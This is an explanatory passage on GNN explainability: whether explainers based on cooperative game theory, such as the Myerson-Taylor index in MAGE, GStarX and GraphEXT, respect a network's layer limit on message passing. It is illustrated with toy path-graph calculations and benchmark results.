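# Should explanations of a black-box graph neural network respect its layer-by-layer message passing?

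## Message passing and what a black-box explainer can ask of it

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. A graph can represent a molecule, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, or a social network, with people as nodes and their ties as edges. Each node has a list of numbers, called its features, which might encode an atom's chemical element or a person's interests. Some GNNs predict a label for each node, and others predict one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations.

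An explainer is a separate program that takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions and returns the nodes or edges that mattered most to that prediction. For a mutagenic molecule, a good explanation might pick out a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms), because chemists know these groups cause mutations.

GNNs move information along edges, one step per layer, so a network with few layers carries it only a short way. Some explainers ignore this limit and treat any two nodes as able to share information if a path connects them, however long it is. Whether this makes their explanations wrong depends on how the network computes its output, what the explainer can measure, and what people want an explanation for.

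### How a signal moves through the layers

*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme, message passing. Every node $v$ starts with its features as its vector $h_v^0$. Layer $t$ then updates all the nodes at once:

$$h_v^{t} = U_t\big(h_v^{t-1},\, m_v^{t}\big), \qquad \text{where} \quad m_v^{t} = \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_t\big(h_v^{t-1},\, h_u^{t-1},\, e_{uv}\big)$$

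Here $N(v)$ is the set of direct neighbours of $v$, and $e_{uv}$ is any features of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The function $M_t$ computes a message from each neighbour, and $U_t$ combines the sum of these messages with the node's own previous vector. Training determines $M_t$ and $U_t$, and every node in a layer uses the same two functions. Other designs replace the sum with another operation that doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours. The widely used graph convolutional network (GCN) also scales down each message according to how many neighbours its sender and receiver have.

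$N(v)$ contains only direct neighbours. In a simple example, five nodes form a row, 1-2-3-4-5, and each update adds the old values of a node's neighbours to its own old value. Node 1 starts at 1 and the others start at 0.

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After two layers | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
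| After three layers | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The signal reaches node 2 in the first layer, node 3 in the second and node 4 in the third. Node 5 stays at zero because the signal would need a fourth layer to reach it. A real GNN uses long vectors and non-linear functions instead of this plain addition. These change the size of the numbers and may suppress a signal altogether, but they cannot carry it further.

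The numbers in the table also count routes. The 5 at node 2 means there are five ways to get from node 1 to node 2 in three steps, if staying put counts as a step. One of them, 1-2-3-2, goes out to node 3 and back.

In a network with $L$ message-passing layers, a node's receptive field is the set of nodes within $L$ hops of it. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) defines this field by the length of the shortest path. Node 5 has the receptive field {4, 5} with one layer, {3, 4, 5} with two and {2, 3, 4, 5} with three. Node 3 is in the middle, so two layers give it the whole path. Changing the features of a node outside the receptive field does not change the node's final vector, whatever the network's weights are.

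### The readout and the computation graph

A GNN that classifies nodes computes each label from the final vector of the node in question. A GNN that classifies whole graphs needs one more stage, the readout. As Muschalik and colleagues write it,

$$f_g(\mathbf{X}) = \sigma\big(\Psi(\{\{f_i(\mathbf{X}) \mid v_i \in V\}\})\big),$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ holds the features of all the nodes, $f_i(\mathbf{X})$ is the final vector of node $i$, $\Psi$ pools these vectors into one (by adding or averaging them, for example), and the output layer $\sigma$ turns the pooled vector into a prediction. If the toy network has three layers and its readout simply adds up the final values, its output is 4 + 5 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 13.

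The readout combines nodes at any distance. Even in a one-layer network, the features of nodes 1 and 5 both feed into the prediction for the graph, although no message from either could reach the other. So the claim that "distant nodes cannot influence each other" is safe for a single node's final vector but needs more care for a graph-level output.

All of this can be drawn as a layered diagram, the computation graph, with one copy of each node per layer and an arrow for every message that can reach the output. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and two co-authors, 2025) formally defines this graph for the prediction at a single node $v$: a copy of node $j$ belongs in layer $\ell$ if $j$ lies within $L - \ell$ hops of $v$. For node 3 of the path and a two-layer network, the bottom row holds all five nodes, the middle row nodes 2, 3 and 4, and the top row only node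 3. Arrows run only upwards, from one row to the next, so the diagram has no cycles even when the input graph does.

The edge between nodes 2 and 3 appears several times in this diagram. In the first layer it carries a message in each direction. In the second layer only the message from 2 to 3 can affect the output, because a message to node 2 would arrive too late. An explanation that gives the edge a single score merges all these uses. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), one of the earliest explainers for GNNs, builds on the observation that the computation graph contains all the information that goes into a prediction. But it reports its result as a subgraph of the input, with one weight per edge.

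### Queries, gradients and hidden vectors

An explainer's access to the model determines how much of this machinery it can use. With strict black-box access, it can only submit inputs and read outputs. To explain a prediction about a molecule, it can submit the molecule with and without some of its atoms and compare the two predictions. Each query returns a single number for the class of interest. Testing every subset of atoms in a 30-atom molecule would take about a billion queries, because there are 2<sup>30</sup> subsets.

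A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. Software computes it by working backwards through the layers, and a single pass gives the rate for every feature and edge weight. This takes far less computation than removing inputs one at a time, but it requires the model's weights. Gradients can also mislead. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, that where the output has flattened out, the gradient is close to zero even for inputs that contributed a lot.

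Hidden vectors are the values $h_v^t$ that the nodes hold after each layer. Someone with access to them can follow a signal from row to row of the computation graph, as in the table above. Some methods need only the last row. For example, the survey describes CAM, which scores nodes by combining their final vectors with the output layer's weights.

The literature doesn't keep these levels separate. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box explainers in the strict sense, as those that only need to query the model's output, but it lists GNNExplainer among them. GNNExplainer uses gradient descent to adjust a mask, which gives every edge a weight. The code in PyTorch Geometric, a popular software library for GNNs, shows this in *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*. Every round runs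 the model forward, computes a loss, sends it backwards through the model and updates the mask.

Two other methods on the same list need still more access to the GNN. PGExplainer, introduced by Luo, Cheng and colleagues in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), trains a second neural network to predict which edges matter, using the GNN's final node vectors as input. GraphMask learns which messages it can drop in each layer, so it needs access to the layers themselves.

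Luo and colleagues instead classify GNNExplainer as a continuation of the "whitebox" line of work. They also use a different criterion, under which white-box methods include any that perturb an input and check what happens downstream, although someone who can only query the model could often do this too. Black-box methods, in their scheme, are those that fit a simpler model to the predictions.

Part of the confusion probably comes from the terms "model-agnostic" and "perturbation-based". Ying and colleagues' method is model-agnostic, as they call it, in the sense that it works for any GNN that follows the message-passing scheme, but a method can meet that description and still need gradients. "Perturbation-based" covers every method that changes the input and watches the output. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) still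 groups GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask under this term. The term fairly describes what the methods do to a graph, but GNNExplainer needs gradients, PGExplainer needs both gradients and final node vectors, and GraphMask works on the messages inside the network. This difference in access matters more than the shared label when deciding whether an explainer can respect the layers.

### Three ways to take something away

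To measure what a node contributes, an explainer has to remove it. There are several ways to remove a node from a GNN, and they leave different message paths intact.

Node deletion removes a node together with its edges. Bui and colleagues use this method. They choose a coalition (the subset of nodes to keep) and run the GNN on those nodes and the edges between them. Deleting node 3 from the path leaves two separate pieces, 1-2 and 4-5. Signals can no longer cross between them, so the deletion removes node 3's own information and also stops it from relaying messages. In a GCN, deletion also leaves the node's neighbours with fewer neighbours, which changes the scaling of the remaining messages.

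Feature masking leaves the graph intact and replaces the node's features with a baseline value. The node still receives messages and passes them on, so every path through the graph remains. Muschalik and colleagues use this method and propose the average features over the whole graph as the baseline. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) presents the explainer SubgraphX, which sets the features to zero.

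An edge mask multiplies the messages along each edge by a weight between 0 and 1. GNNExplainer gives each edge one weight and looks for weights that preserve the prediction while keeping as few edges as possible, then drops the edges with low weights. Every layer uses the same weights. In PyTorch Geometric's *utils.py*, a loop attaches the mask to each message-passing layer. So the method can weaken edge 2-3 throughout the network, but it cannot switch the edge off in the second layer and leave it on in the third.

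The toy network shows how much the choice matters. It has three layers, the signal starts at node 1, and the readout sums the final values.

| Change | Message paths that remain | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 13 |
| Delete node 3 | Those within 1-2 and those within 4-5 | 8 |
| Set the feature of node 3 to zero | All | 13 |
| Set the feature of node 3 to the average, 0.2 | All | 18 |
| Give edge 2-3 the weight $w$ in every layer | All, but weaker by a factor $w$ for each crossing of the edge | $8 + 4w + w^2$ |

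Node 3's score, the drop in output when the node is removed, is 5 under deletion, 0 under masking with zero and −5 under masking with the average. None of these scores is a mistake. Node 3 has no signal of its own, so masking it with zero changes nothing. But it relays node 1's signal, which deletion cuts off. Masking with the average adds a signal that was never there, so the output rises. Plain addition exaggerates the size of these effects, but not their direction. A comparison of two explainers partly measures the removal method unless both remove things in the same way.

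The squared term in the last row of the table comes from the route 1-2-3-2, which crosses the edge twice and so multiplies by its weight twice. He and Mishne note more generally that, with a shared mask, even a linear GNN can respond non-linearly to its edge weights. The gradient for an edge can therefore differ from the effect of removing it, even in a very simple network. At $w = 1$, the gradient of the output is 6, but removing the edge lowers the output by only 5.

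The altered graph may also be unlike the graphs the model was trained on. Muschalik and colleagues prefer masking to deletion because a GNN is fitted to the kinds of graphs in its training data, such as whole molecules, and performs poorly on isolated fragments. Deletion does have this weakness, but masking has a similar one, because an atom with features averaged over a molecule doesn't correspond to any element. Yuan and colleagues warn in their survey that soft edge masks can also cause "introduced evidence", where a weight strictly between 0 and 1 may add noise or meaning that the original graph did not have. Weights of exactly 0 or 1 avoid this but make the search harder, because gradient descent needs values it can change gradually.

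Edge masks are also difficult to use with only query access, because the model has to accept edge weights as input. In the example code for GNNExplainer in DGL, another GNN library, the model takes edge weights as an optional input, so an outsider could try different weights by hand. If the model has no such input, the mask has to be applied inside the layers, as it is in PyTorch Geometric, and this requires more than black-box access even without computing a gradient.

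### How far explainers search

Some explainers respect the number of layers, at least partly. When the prediction concerns one node, they commonly restrict the search to its $L$-hop neighbourhood, since nothing outside it can affect the prediction. PyTorch Geometric's *base.py* counts the model's message-passing layers, takes the nodes and edges within that many hops of the target, and sets all other scores to zero. In DGL, the user specifies the number of hops. The restriction does not reduce accuracy and saves a lot of computation on large graphs.

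It does require knowing $L$, a property of the architecture that a single query does not reveal. PyTorch Geometric reads $L$ from the model's code. Strictly speaking, this is more than black-box access, but it is much less than access to the weights, and the model's owner could publish $L$ without revealing anything else.

When a prediction is about a whole graph, explainers usually don't limit which nodes and edges they consider. The same PyTorch Geometric function applies no restriction if it receives no target node, and a comment in the code reads "Consider all nodes and edges." Dive into Graphs, a third library, has a function that extracts a node's neighbourhood but uses the whole graph by default. This is a reasonable default because every node lies in its own receptive field and the readout pools the final vectors of all nodes, so no node can safely be left out. Ying and colleagues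 note that, with their method, an explanation for a single node tends to be connected, because a disconnected edge cannot influence the result, while an explanation for a whole graph may consist of several separate pieces.

SubgraphX is an exception. It scores a candidate subgraph by how much it adds to various coalitions of other nodes, and it draws those nodes only from within $L$ hops of the subgraph, including for graph classification. Yuan and colleagues present this limit as a way to save computation. They argue that a subgraph "mostly interacts" with nodes in that range, and by writing "mostly" they concede that the limit is an approximation.

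The usual graph-level explainer has no rule about distance. The network's layers still limit, by distance, which nodes' signals can combine in the same final vector, but cutting off part of the graph does not capture that limit.

### The open question

Bui and colleagues ran into this problem with an explainer for whole-graph predictions. Their method uses the Myerson-Taylor index, a rule from cooperative game theory that divides credit among nodes according to which are connected. They argue that the rule resembles message passing because both let information flow only between connected nodes. The resemblance holds for nodes in separate components, but within one component the rule does not distinguish direct neighbours from nodes twenty hops apart.

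The paper notes in its paragraph on limitations that the index, because it treats the GNN as a black box, allows "unrestricted information sharing among nodes in a connected component", which may not match the way a real GNN passes information layer by layer. It leaves this discrepancy as an open question. On the five-node path with a one-layer network, the feature of node 1 affects only the final vectors of nodes 1 and 2, while the index allows all five nodes to work together as one group.

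This may not do any harm. The explainer still computes the index by querying the GNN, which applies its layer limit every time it runs. If nodes 1 and 5 have no joint effect on the output, the queries may show this even if the explainer doesn't impose the limit itself. Whether they do depends on the readout and how the explainer removes nodes.

The answer also depends on what "faithful" means, since people use the word in two senses. Functional faithfulness means that an explanation agrees with how the output changes when the input changes. Mechanistic faithfulness means that it agrees with the intermediate steps by which the model computes that output. An explanation can be functionally faithful without being mechanistically faithful, because different intermediate steps can lead to the same outputs.

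## Sharing credit within connected components

The Myerson-Taylor index belongs to a family of rules from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members earn together. An explainer that uses such a rule treats the nodes as players and the model's output on a coalition as the amount that coalition earns, called its worth. The rules differ in how they handle coalitions that split into disconnected pieces, and none of them uses the network's number of layers.

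### The Shapley value and disconnected coalitions

To find Shapley values, one imagines adding the nodes to an empty graph in a random order and noting how much the output changes at each step. A node's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In a form equivalent to the one that Bui and colleagues use, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq V \setminus \{i\}} \frac{t!\,(n-t-1)!}{n!}\, \big(f(T \cup i) - f(T)\big),$$

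where $V$ is the set of all $n$ nodes, $T$ is a coalition of $t$ nodes and $f(T)$ is the model's output on it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the nodes in $T$ come before node $i$. It depends on how many nodes $T$ has, but not on where those nodes are in the graph.

One of the six orders for adding the nodes of the path 1-2-3 is 3, 1, 2. Node 1 then joins node 3 while node 2 is still missing, so the explainer has to query the model on two nodes with no edge between them. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, object to such queries. They treat a sentence as a line of words, and their example is a film review containing "not heartwarming or entertaining". To find the Shapley value of "not", an explainer also has to run the model on "It not heartwarming", which hardly ever occurs in real text, so the model's response to it may not mean much.

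In *GStarX*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) give an example where the combination itself is misleading. A review calls something good-natured and "not a bad way to spend an hour". The coalition of "not" and "good" lowers the score of "good", although "not" modifies "bad". Bui and colleagues object more generally that such fragments are unlike the graphs in the training data.

Feature masking never disconnects a coalition, but the graph explainers in this family delete nodes, so they need a rule for the pieces.

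### Myerson's modified game

The economist Roger Myerson proposed such a rule in 1977, for players who can cooperate only if a chain of links joins them. He kept the Shapley formula and changed the worth of disconnected coalitions:

$$f|_E(T) = \sum_{R \in \zeta(T)} f(R)$$

Here $\zeta(T)$ is the set of connected components of $T$. A connected coalition keeps its original worth, while a disconnected one is worth the sum of its components' separate worths, so combining them neither adds nor removes worth. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this modified game.

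For example, in the three-layer toy network from earlier, node 1 starts at 1 and the other four nodes start at 0. The coalition {1, 2, 4, 5} is disconnected because node 3 is missing. After three layers, nodes 1 and 2 each hold 4, and nodes 4 and 5 hold 0.

| Readout | Output on {1, 2} | Output on {4, 5} | Myerson worth of {1, 2, 4, 5} | Network's output on {1, 2, 4, 5} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
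| Mean | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

With a sum readout, the modified game changes nothing here. With a mean readout, the Myerson worth is twice the network's real output, because nodes 4 and 5 pull the average down when all four nodes are in the graph. Probabilities are a bigger problem because two fragments that each give a 0.9 probability of causing mutations have a joint worth of 1.8, and a probability can't exceed 1. The Myerson value assumes that separate pieces don't affect each other's contribution to the output, which isn't true for some readouts.

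Disconnected coalitions add no information to the modified game, so the Myerson value can be written as a weighted sum over connected sets alone. Suppose the nodes again arrive in a random order. On arrival, node $i$ links up with some of the nodes already there, and together they form a connected set $U$. This happens if the rest of $U$ came earlier and all the outside neighbours of $U$ come later. If $U$ has $u$ members and $l$ outside neighbours, the probability is

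$$w(U) = \frac{(u-1)!\; l!}{(u+l)!}.$$

The Myerson value of node $i$ multiplies this weight by what $i$ adds to $U$, then sums over every connected set that contains $i$.

Chen and colleagues use the weight $2/\big((u+2)(u+1)u\big)$ in their C-Shapley method, which is the formula above with $l = 2$. It fits a run of words in the middle of a sentence, which has one neighbour on each side. They state that C-Shapley is exactly the Myerson value once it includes connected sets of every size. Zhang and colleagues point out that this fails at the ends of the line. For node 1 of the three-node path, the C-Shapley weights are 1/3, 1/12 and 1/30, which add up to less than half, while the correct ones are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. (Their own general formula has $l$ where it should have $l!$, which makes a difference once a set has three or more outside neighbours.)

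C-Shapley can optionally restrict the connected sets to nodes within $k$ hops of the node it is scoring. But Chen and colleagues choose $k$ based on how many queries they can run, and they explain text and image classifiers, not GNNs.

### GStarX and the comparison with message passing

Zhang and colleagues also object to the Myerson value because its definition requires that cutting an edge change the scores of its two end nodes by the same amount. They find this unrealistic when one end is a hub and the other is a leaf with no other neighbours, since the cut isolates only the leaf. Their explainer, GStarX, instead uses a rule that Gérard Hamiache and Florian Navarro published in 2020.

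The Hamiache-Navarro value starts from the surplus that a coalition $S$ creates with a neighbouring node $j$:

$$p(j, S) = v(S \cup j) - v(S) - v(j)$$

The function $v$ gives the worth of a coalition. The next step is to build a new game, the associated game, in which each connected coalition keeps its old worth and receives a small share $\tau$ of its surplus with every neighbour:

$$v^*_\tau(S) = v(S) + \tau \sum_{j} p(j, S)$$

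A disconnected coalition's worth is again the sum of its components' worths. The same procedure then repeats on each new game until the worths stop changing. A node's score is the worth of that node alone in this final game, called the limit game.

A two-node example shows how this works. In the three-layer toy network with a sum readout, node 1 alone has an output of 1, node 2 alone has 0, and the pair has 8, so the surplus is 7. With $\tau = 0.01$, the value in GStarX, each node receives 0.07 in the first round. This leaves a surplus of 6.86, so each receives 0.0686 in the second. The amounts shrink by 2% each round, and in the limit each node has received half of the original surplus. Node 1 ends up with 4.5 and node 2 with 3.5.

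Zhang and colleagues argue that this procedure closely resembles message passing and is identical to it for single nodes. The two are similar in that both are iterative and work through direct neighbours. After one round, a node's worth depends on coalitions that reach one hop away, and after two rounds, on coalitions that reach two hops away.

"Exactly" is too strong, however. In message passing, a node's neighbours send messages computed from their own vectors. A surplus instead depends on the worth of the pair, which the procedure has to update separately in every round, along with the worth of every larger coalition.

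The number of rounds matters more for the comparison. A GNN with three layers stops after three updates, whereas the surplus allocation runs until it converges. In the example, three rounds allocate only about 6% of the surplus. GStarX represents a round as a matrix and squares it repeatedly, so ten squarings cover 1,024 rounds. Stopping after $L$ rounds wouldn't resolve this mismatch, because the scores would depend on the arbitrary choice of $\tau$ and no longer add up to the output. In the limit, $\tau$ has no effect as long as it is small enough.

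The Hamiache-Navarro value gives less weight to distant cooperation. The table compares the weights that the three rules give to node 1's contributions on the path 1-2-3. The last column comes from taking the procedure to its limit.

| Nodes already present | Shapley | Myerson | Hamiache-Navarro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

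The case where only the direct neighbour takes part gets more weight than it does under the Myerson value, and the case where node 3 takes part gets less. This preference for near neighbours depends only on the graph, so the weights are the same for a one-layer network, in which node 3 cannot send anything to node 1, and a ten-layer network, in which it can.

Zhang and colleagues considered using the number of layers, $L$. Earlier Shapley-based explainers ignore nodes more than $L$ hops away, which Zhang and colleagues call a naive way of using the graph. They argue that the cutoff removes nothing when $L$ exceeds the longest distance in the graph, and that inside the cutoff the explainer still treats all coalitions as if the graph had no structure. The first point is not much of a problem, because if the network has enough layers for every node to reach every other, there is no layer limit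 for an explanation to respect. The second is a good argument against combining a cutoff with the plain Shapley value, but it doesn't rule out building $L$ into a rule that already respects connections.

GStarX runs the full procedure only on graphs of up to ten nodes. For larger graphs, it samples subgraphs of fewer than ten nodes, scores the nodes within each and averages the results. This limits how many nodes can share credit, but the limit exists to save computing time and is unrelated to the network's depth.

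Zhang and colleagues tested GStarX on six datasets, mainly with three-layer GCNs that used mean or max pooling. They defined a coalition's worth as the probability of the predicted class minus that probability's average over the dataset. GStarX scored best on four of the six datasets on a measure that combines how the output responds to keeping the chosen nodes and to removing them. Its average score was 0.573, compared with 0.557 for SubgraphX and 0.511 for GraphSVX, which computes Shapley values for nodes. For one mutagenic molecule, GStarX selected only the oxygen atoms of the nitro groups, which scored better than the complete groups.

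Bui and colleagues later got much worse results from GStarX. On graphs of mutagenic molecules, it did no better than chance at recovering the chemical groups that experts consider responsible. The two findings may both be right, because a few separate oxygen atoms may be enough for the model's prediction but match poorly when the expected answer is a whole nitro group.

### Credit for pairs of nodes

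Scores for single nodes don't show which nodes work together. The Myerson-Taylor index also gives scores to groups of up to $k$ nodes, and Bui and colleagues use it with $k = 2$. For a pair of nodes $i$ and $j$, it starts from the difference

$$\delta_{ij}(T) = f|_E(T \cup ij) - f|_E(T \cup i) - f|_E(T \cup j) + f|_E(T).$$

This measures how much more the two nodes add to coalition $T$ together than they do separately. The index averages the difference over all coalitions that contain neither node:

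$$\Psi_{ij} = \frac{2}{|V|} \sum_{T \subseteq V \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{1}{\binom{|V|-1}{|T|}}\, \delta_{ij}(T)$$

A single node's score is the model's output when that node is alone in the graph. Replacing $f|_E$ with the original $f$ gives the Shapley-Taylor index, an older rule that ignores the edges.

On the path 1-2-3, nodes 1 and 3 have no joint effect when node 2 is missing, because the modified game adds up separate pieces. Only the case with node 2 present remains:

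$$\Psi_{13} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(f(123) - f(12) - f(23) + f(2)\big)$$

Suppose again that the signal starts at node 1 and the readout is a sum. With three layers, the output is 12 on the whole path, 8 on nodes 1 and 2, and 0 in the other two cases, so the pair's score is 4/3. With one layer, the output is 2 both on the whole path and on nodes 1 and 2, so the score is 0. The formula is the same for both networks, so the zero comes from the second network's limited depth.

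Bui and colleagues prove that their index is the only one that satisfies five conditions, or axioms:

- Linearity: if one model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Restricted null player: if a node never adds more than its own separate output when it completes a connected coalition, it receives that output as its score and gets no credit for interactions.
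- Coalitional fairness: if two models differ only in their output on one connected coalition, the difference changes the scores of all equally large groups inside that coalition by the same amount.
- Interaction distribution: if a model outputs 1 when every node of a connected set is present and 0 otherwise, smaller groups within that set get no credit, unless they have the maximum size $k$.
- Component efficiency: the scores within each connected component of the graph add up to the model's output on that component, minus its output on an empty graph.

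### Where the sharing becomes unrestricted

The modified game uses the edges only to distinguish connected coalitions from disconnected ones. A connected coalition can have any diameter, the longest distance between two of its nodes. Five nodes in a row have a diameter of four and five nodes in a star have a diameter of two, but in both cases the coalition's worth is the model's output for it. The weight $w(U)$ in the Myerson value likewise depends on the size of the set and its number of outside neighbours, not on how far node $i$ is from the other members.

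Linearity and the restricted null player axiom together make disconnected coalitions irrelevant. Coalitional fairness then ensures that credit within a connected coalition doesn't depend on the distance between nodes. Suppose a model outputs 1 if all five nodes of the path are present and 0 otherwise. The index gives each of the ten pairs of nodes 1/10, so nodes 1 and 5 get as much credit as nodes 1 and 2. None of the five axioms refers to the distance between two nodes, $L$, or the network's intermediate vectors.

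An equal split is reasonable for this model because its output requires all five nodes and all matter equally. The distance between nodes 1 and 5 is no reason to adjust their scores. However, a GNN with few layers may be unable to compute such a function, depending on its readout. The index allows for interactions that the network may never produce, although their scores can still be zero, as in the one-layer example.

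The rule also reduces the number of model queries, because the worth of a disconnected coalition comes from its components and the explainer only needs to query the model on connected coalitions. A path of 30 nodes has 465 connected subsets, compared with about a billion subsets in total. Molecules of the same size with branches and rings have more connected subsets, but still far fewer than a billion.

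### How MAGE uses the index

MAGE, Bui and colleagues' explainer, first estimates the index for all pairs of nodes by sampling 200 random orders. It then searches for motifs, small connected subgraphs that strongly affect the prediction. The user sets the maximum number of motifs and the maximum total number of nodes. A motif's score is the sum of the scores inside it, and a setting determines how much positive and negative scores count. An optimisation program looks for the non-overlapping motifs with the largest total scores in absolute value.

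Negative scores allow MAGE to find parts of a graph that count against the prediction. In one test, the researchers added a ring of five nodes to a graph that a model had correctly classified as containing a grid. With equal weight on positive and negative scores, MAGE highlighted both the grid and the ring. The ring had probably pushed the model towards the other class, graphs containing a "house" (a square with a triangular roof).

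Bui and colleagues tested MAGE on ten datasets: five of artificial graphs with known motifs, two of molecules, two of sentences and one of digit images. They used three GNN architectures: GCN, GIN (which adds up neighbours' vectors) and GAT (which learns how much weight to give each neighbour). They left out GAT on the artificial graphs, where its accuracy was only 41% to 52%.

The table shows results for GCNs on datasets with a single motif per graph. An F1 score of 1 means the explainer picked exactly the expected nodes, and 0 means it picked none of them.

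| Dataset | MAGE (F1) | Best other method (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs (house or five-node ring) | 0.858 | 0.634 (GradCAM) |
| BA-HouseGrid (house or 3×3 grid) | 0.832 | 0.587 (MatchExplainer) |
| SPMotif (house, ring or crane) | 0.547 | 0.542 (SubgraphX) |
| MNIST75SP (digits) | 0.634 | 0.280 (GStarX) |

MAGE also identified the relevant chemical groups in the mutagenic molecules perfectly with a GIN and almost perfectly with a GCN. On sentences, which have no expected explanation, it had the best fidelity scores. These measure how much the prediction depends on the chosen words. For GCNs, MAGE needed 2,000 to 3,000 queries per sentence, while GStarX needed 17,000 to 20,000.

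It did not score highest in every test. GradCAM, which uses gradients and hidden vectors, was better at finding benzene rings when explaining a GCN (0.669 against 0.584 on a measure of how well the motifs match) and at finding the motifs of SPMotif when explaining a GIN (an F1 of 0.776 against 0.630). So access to the model's internals can still help more than a better way of dividing credit.

To find out what the edges contribute, the researchers replaced the Myerson-Taylor index with the Shapley-Taylor index and left the rest of MAGE unchanged. They also tried both versions without requiring motifs to be connected.

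| Version of MAGE | F1 on BA-2Motifs | F1 on BA-HouseGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor, motifs may be disconnected | 0.699 | 0.634 |
| Shapley-Taylor, connected motifs | 0.709 | 0.636 |
| Myerson-Taylor, motifs may be disconnected | 0.854 | 0.819 |
| Myerson-Taylor, connected motifs | 0.858 | 0.832 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the index, and requiring connected motifs adds at most 0.013. However, Myerson-Taylor's advantage over Shapley-Taylor shrinks when the index also covers groups of three nodes. On BA-2Motifs, Shapley-Taylor then reaches 0.92 and Myerson-Taylor 0.96. Measuring larger groups can provide much of the benefit that the edges provide for pairs, but it took 343,000 queries per graph with Shapley-Taylor and 25,000 with Myerson-Taylor.

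Bui and colleagues also ran a comparison that bears more directly on distance. They replaced the index with scores from explainers that rate single edges, so two nodes without a direct edge had no interaction. On BA-2Motifs, the better of these versions reached an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.86 for MAGE. They attribute MAGE's lead to its ability to credit nodes several hops apart. A one-hop limit seems too strict, although the replacement explainers also differ from MAGE in other ways. The researchers did not test a version that limits interactions to as many hops as the network has layers, which is the comparison needed to address the open question.

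These benchmarks are probably a poor test of that question anyway. A house, a five-node ring and a nitro group all have a diameter of two, and a benzene ring has a diameter of three. Only the 3×3 grid, with a diameter of four, exceeds the reach of a typical three-layer network. An explainer could badly misjudge interactions between nodes ten hops apart and still find these motifs.

The Myerson-Taylor index also did well on models that don't pass messages along a graph. One experiment divided photographs into 49 patches each and treated adjacent patches as connected. One of the models was a vision transformer, in which every patch can exchange information with every other in each layer. The average error in predicting the output from a group of patches was 0.032 with Myerson-Taylor and 0.062 with Shapley-Taylor. The grid of adjacent patches doesn't describe how this model works, so the index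 can improve an explanation without matching the model's internal steps. Its success on GNNs is only weak evidence that it reflects how they pass messages.

The readout also matters, because it determines whether separate pieces add up. Bui and colleagues define the model's output as a "probability or logit" (a logit is the raw score before it is converted into a probability) but don't say which they used. Their appendix lists each network's accuracy, but not its readout or number of layers. Both they and Zhang and colleagues took their GNN code from Dive into Graphs, and Zhang and colleagues' networks had three layers and mean or max pooling. MAGE's networks may have been similar. If so, the modified game gave disconnected coalitions a worth that the networks would not have produced.

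### GraphEXT

*Explainable Graph Neural Networks via Structural Externalities* (Wu, Hao and Fan, 2025) later introduced GraphEXT, a method that makes a coalition's worth depend on how the other nodes are grouped. In economics, an externality is an activity's effect on someone who takes no part in it, such as pollution from a factory. GraphEXT treats the structure of the graph as an externality.

The method repeatedly splits the graph by dividing its nodes into random groups. It moves the nodes one by one, in a random order, into a new coalition. After each move, it queries the GNN on this coalition and counts the change in output towards the moved node's score. The final score is an average over many divisions and orders. Wu and colleagues report higher fidelity than existing methods across several GNN architectures.

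GraphEXT adopts Myerson's treatment of components. The worth of a connected component is the GNN's output on it, whatever its diameter, so the number of layers matters no more than it does in MAGE. Unlike Bui and colleagues, Wu and colleagues present the sum over components as a fact about GNNs. They reason that each node only aggregates messages from its neighbours, so the outputs for separate components are independent and add up to the output for the whole graph. The final node vectors of separate components are indeed independent. But the outputs add up only if the readout is additive, whereas the GNN they describe typically ends with average pooling, a further neural network and a probability for each class.

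## How the number of layers limits which nodes can interact

The number of layers limits which scores the rules in the Myerson family can produce, even though those rules ignore it. For a large class of GNNs, Muschalik and colleagues prove that two nodes can jointly affect a prediction only if some node's receptive field contains both. Pairs too far apart to share a receptive field therefore get a score of zero, even if the explainer has no rule about distance.

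### Möbius interactions

The proof uses the Möbius interaction to measure joint effects. For a set of nodes, this is the part of the output that the set produces jointly and no smaller subset accounts for. Game theorists also call it the Harsanyi dividend.

*Weighted Proportional Toll Sharing on General Highway Networks* (Shan and Chu, 2026) studies how to divide toll revenue among road segments. In one of its examples, trips that use segments 1 and 2 bring in 60, and trips that use segments 2 and 3 bring in 30. The three segments together earn 90, but their three-way interaction is zero because the two pairs already account for all the revenue.

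For a set $S$ and a model output $f$, the interaction is

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(T).$$

For two nodes, the interaction is $f(\{i,j\}) - f(\{i\}) - f(\{j\}) + f(\emptyset)$, which is what the pair adds beyond the two nodes' separate contributions. For larger sets, the alternating signs remove everything that smaller subsets contribute. The interactions of all subsets of $T$ sum to $f(T)$, so the interactions contain the same information as the full list of outputs.

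The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the nodes in the set:

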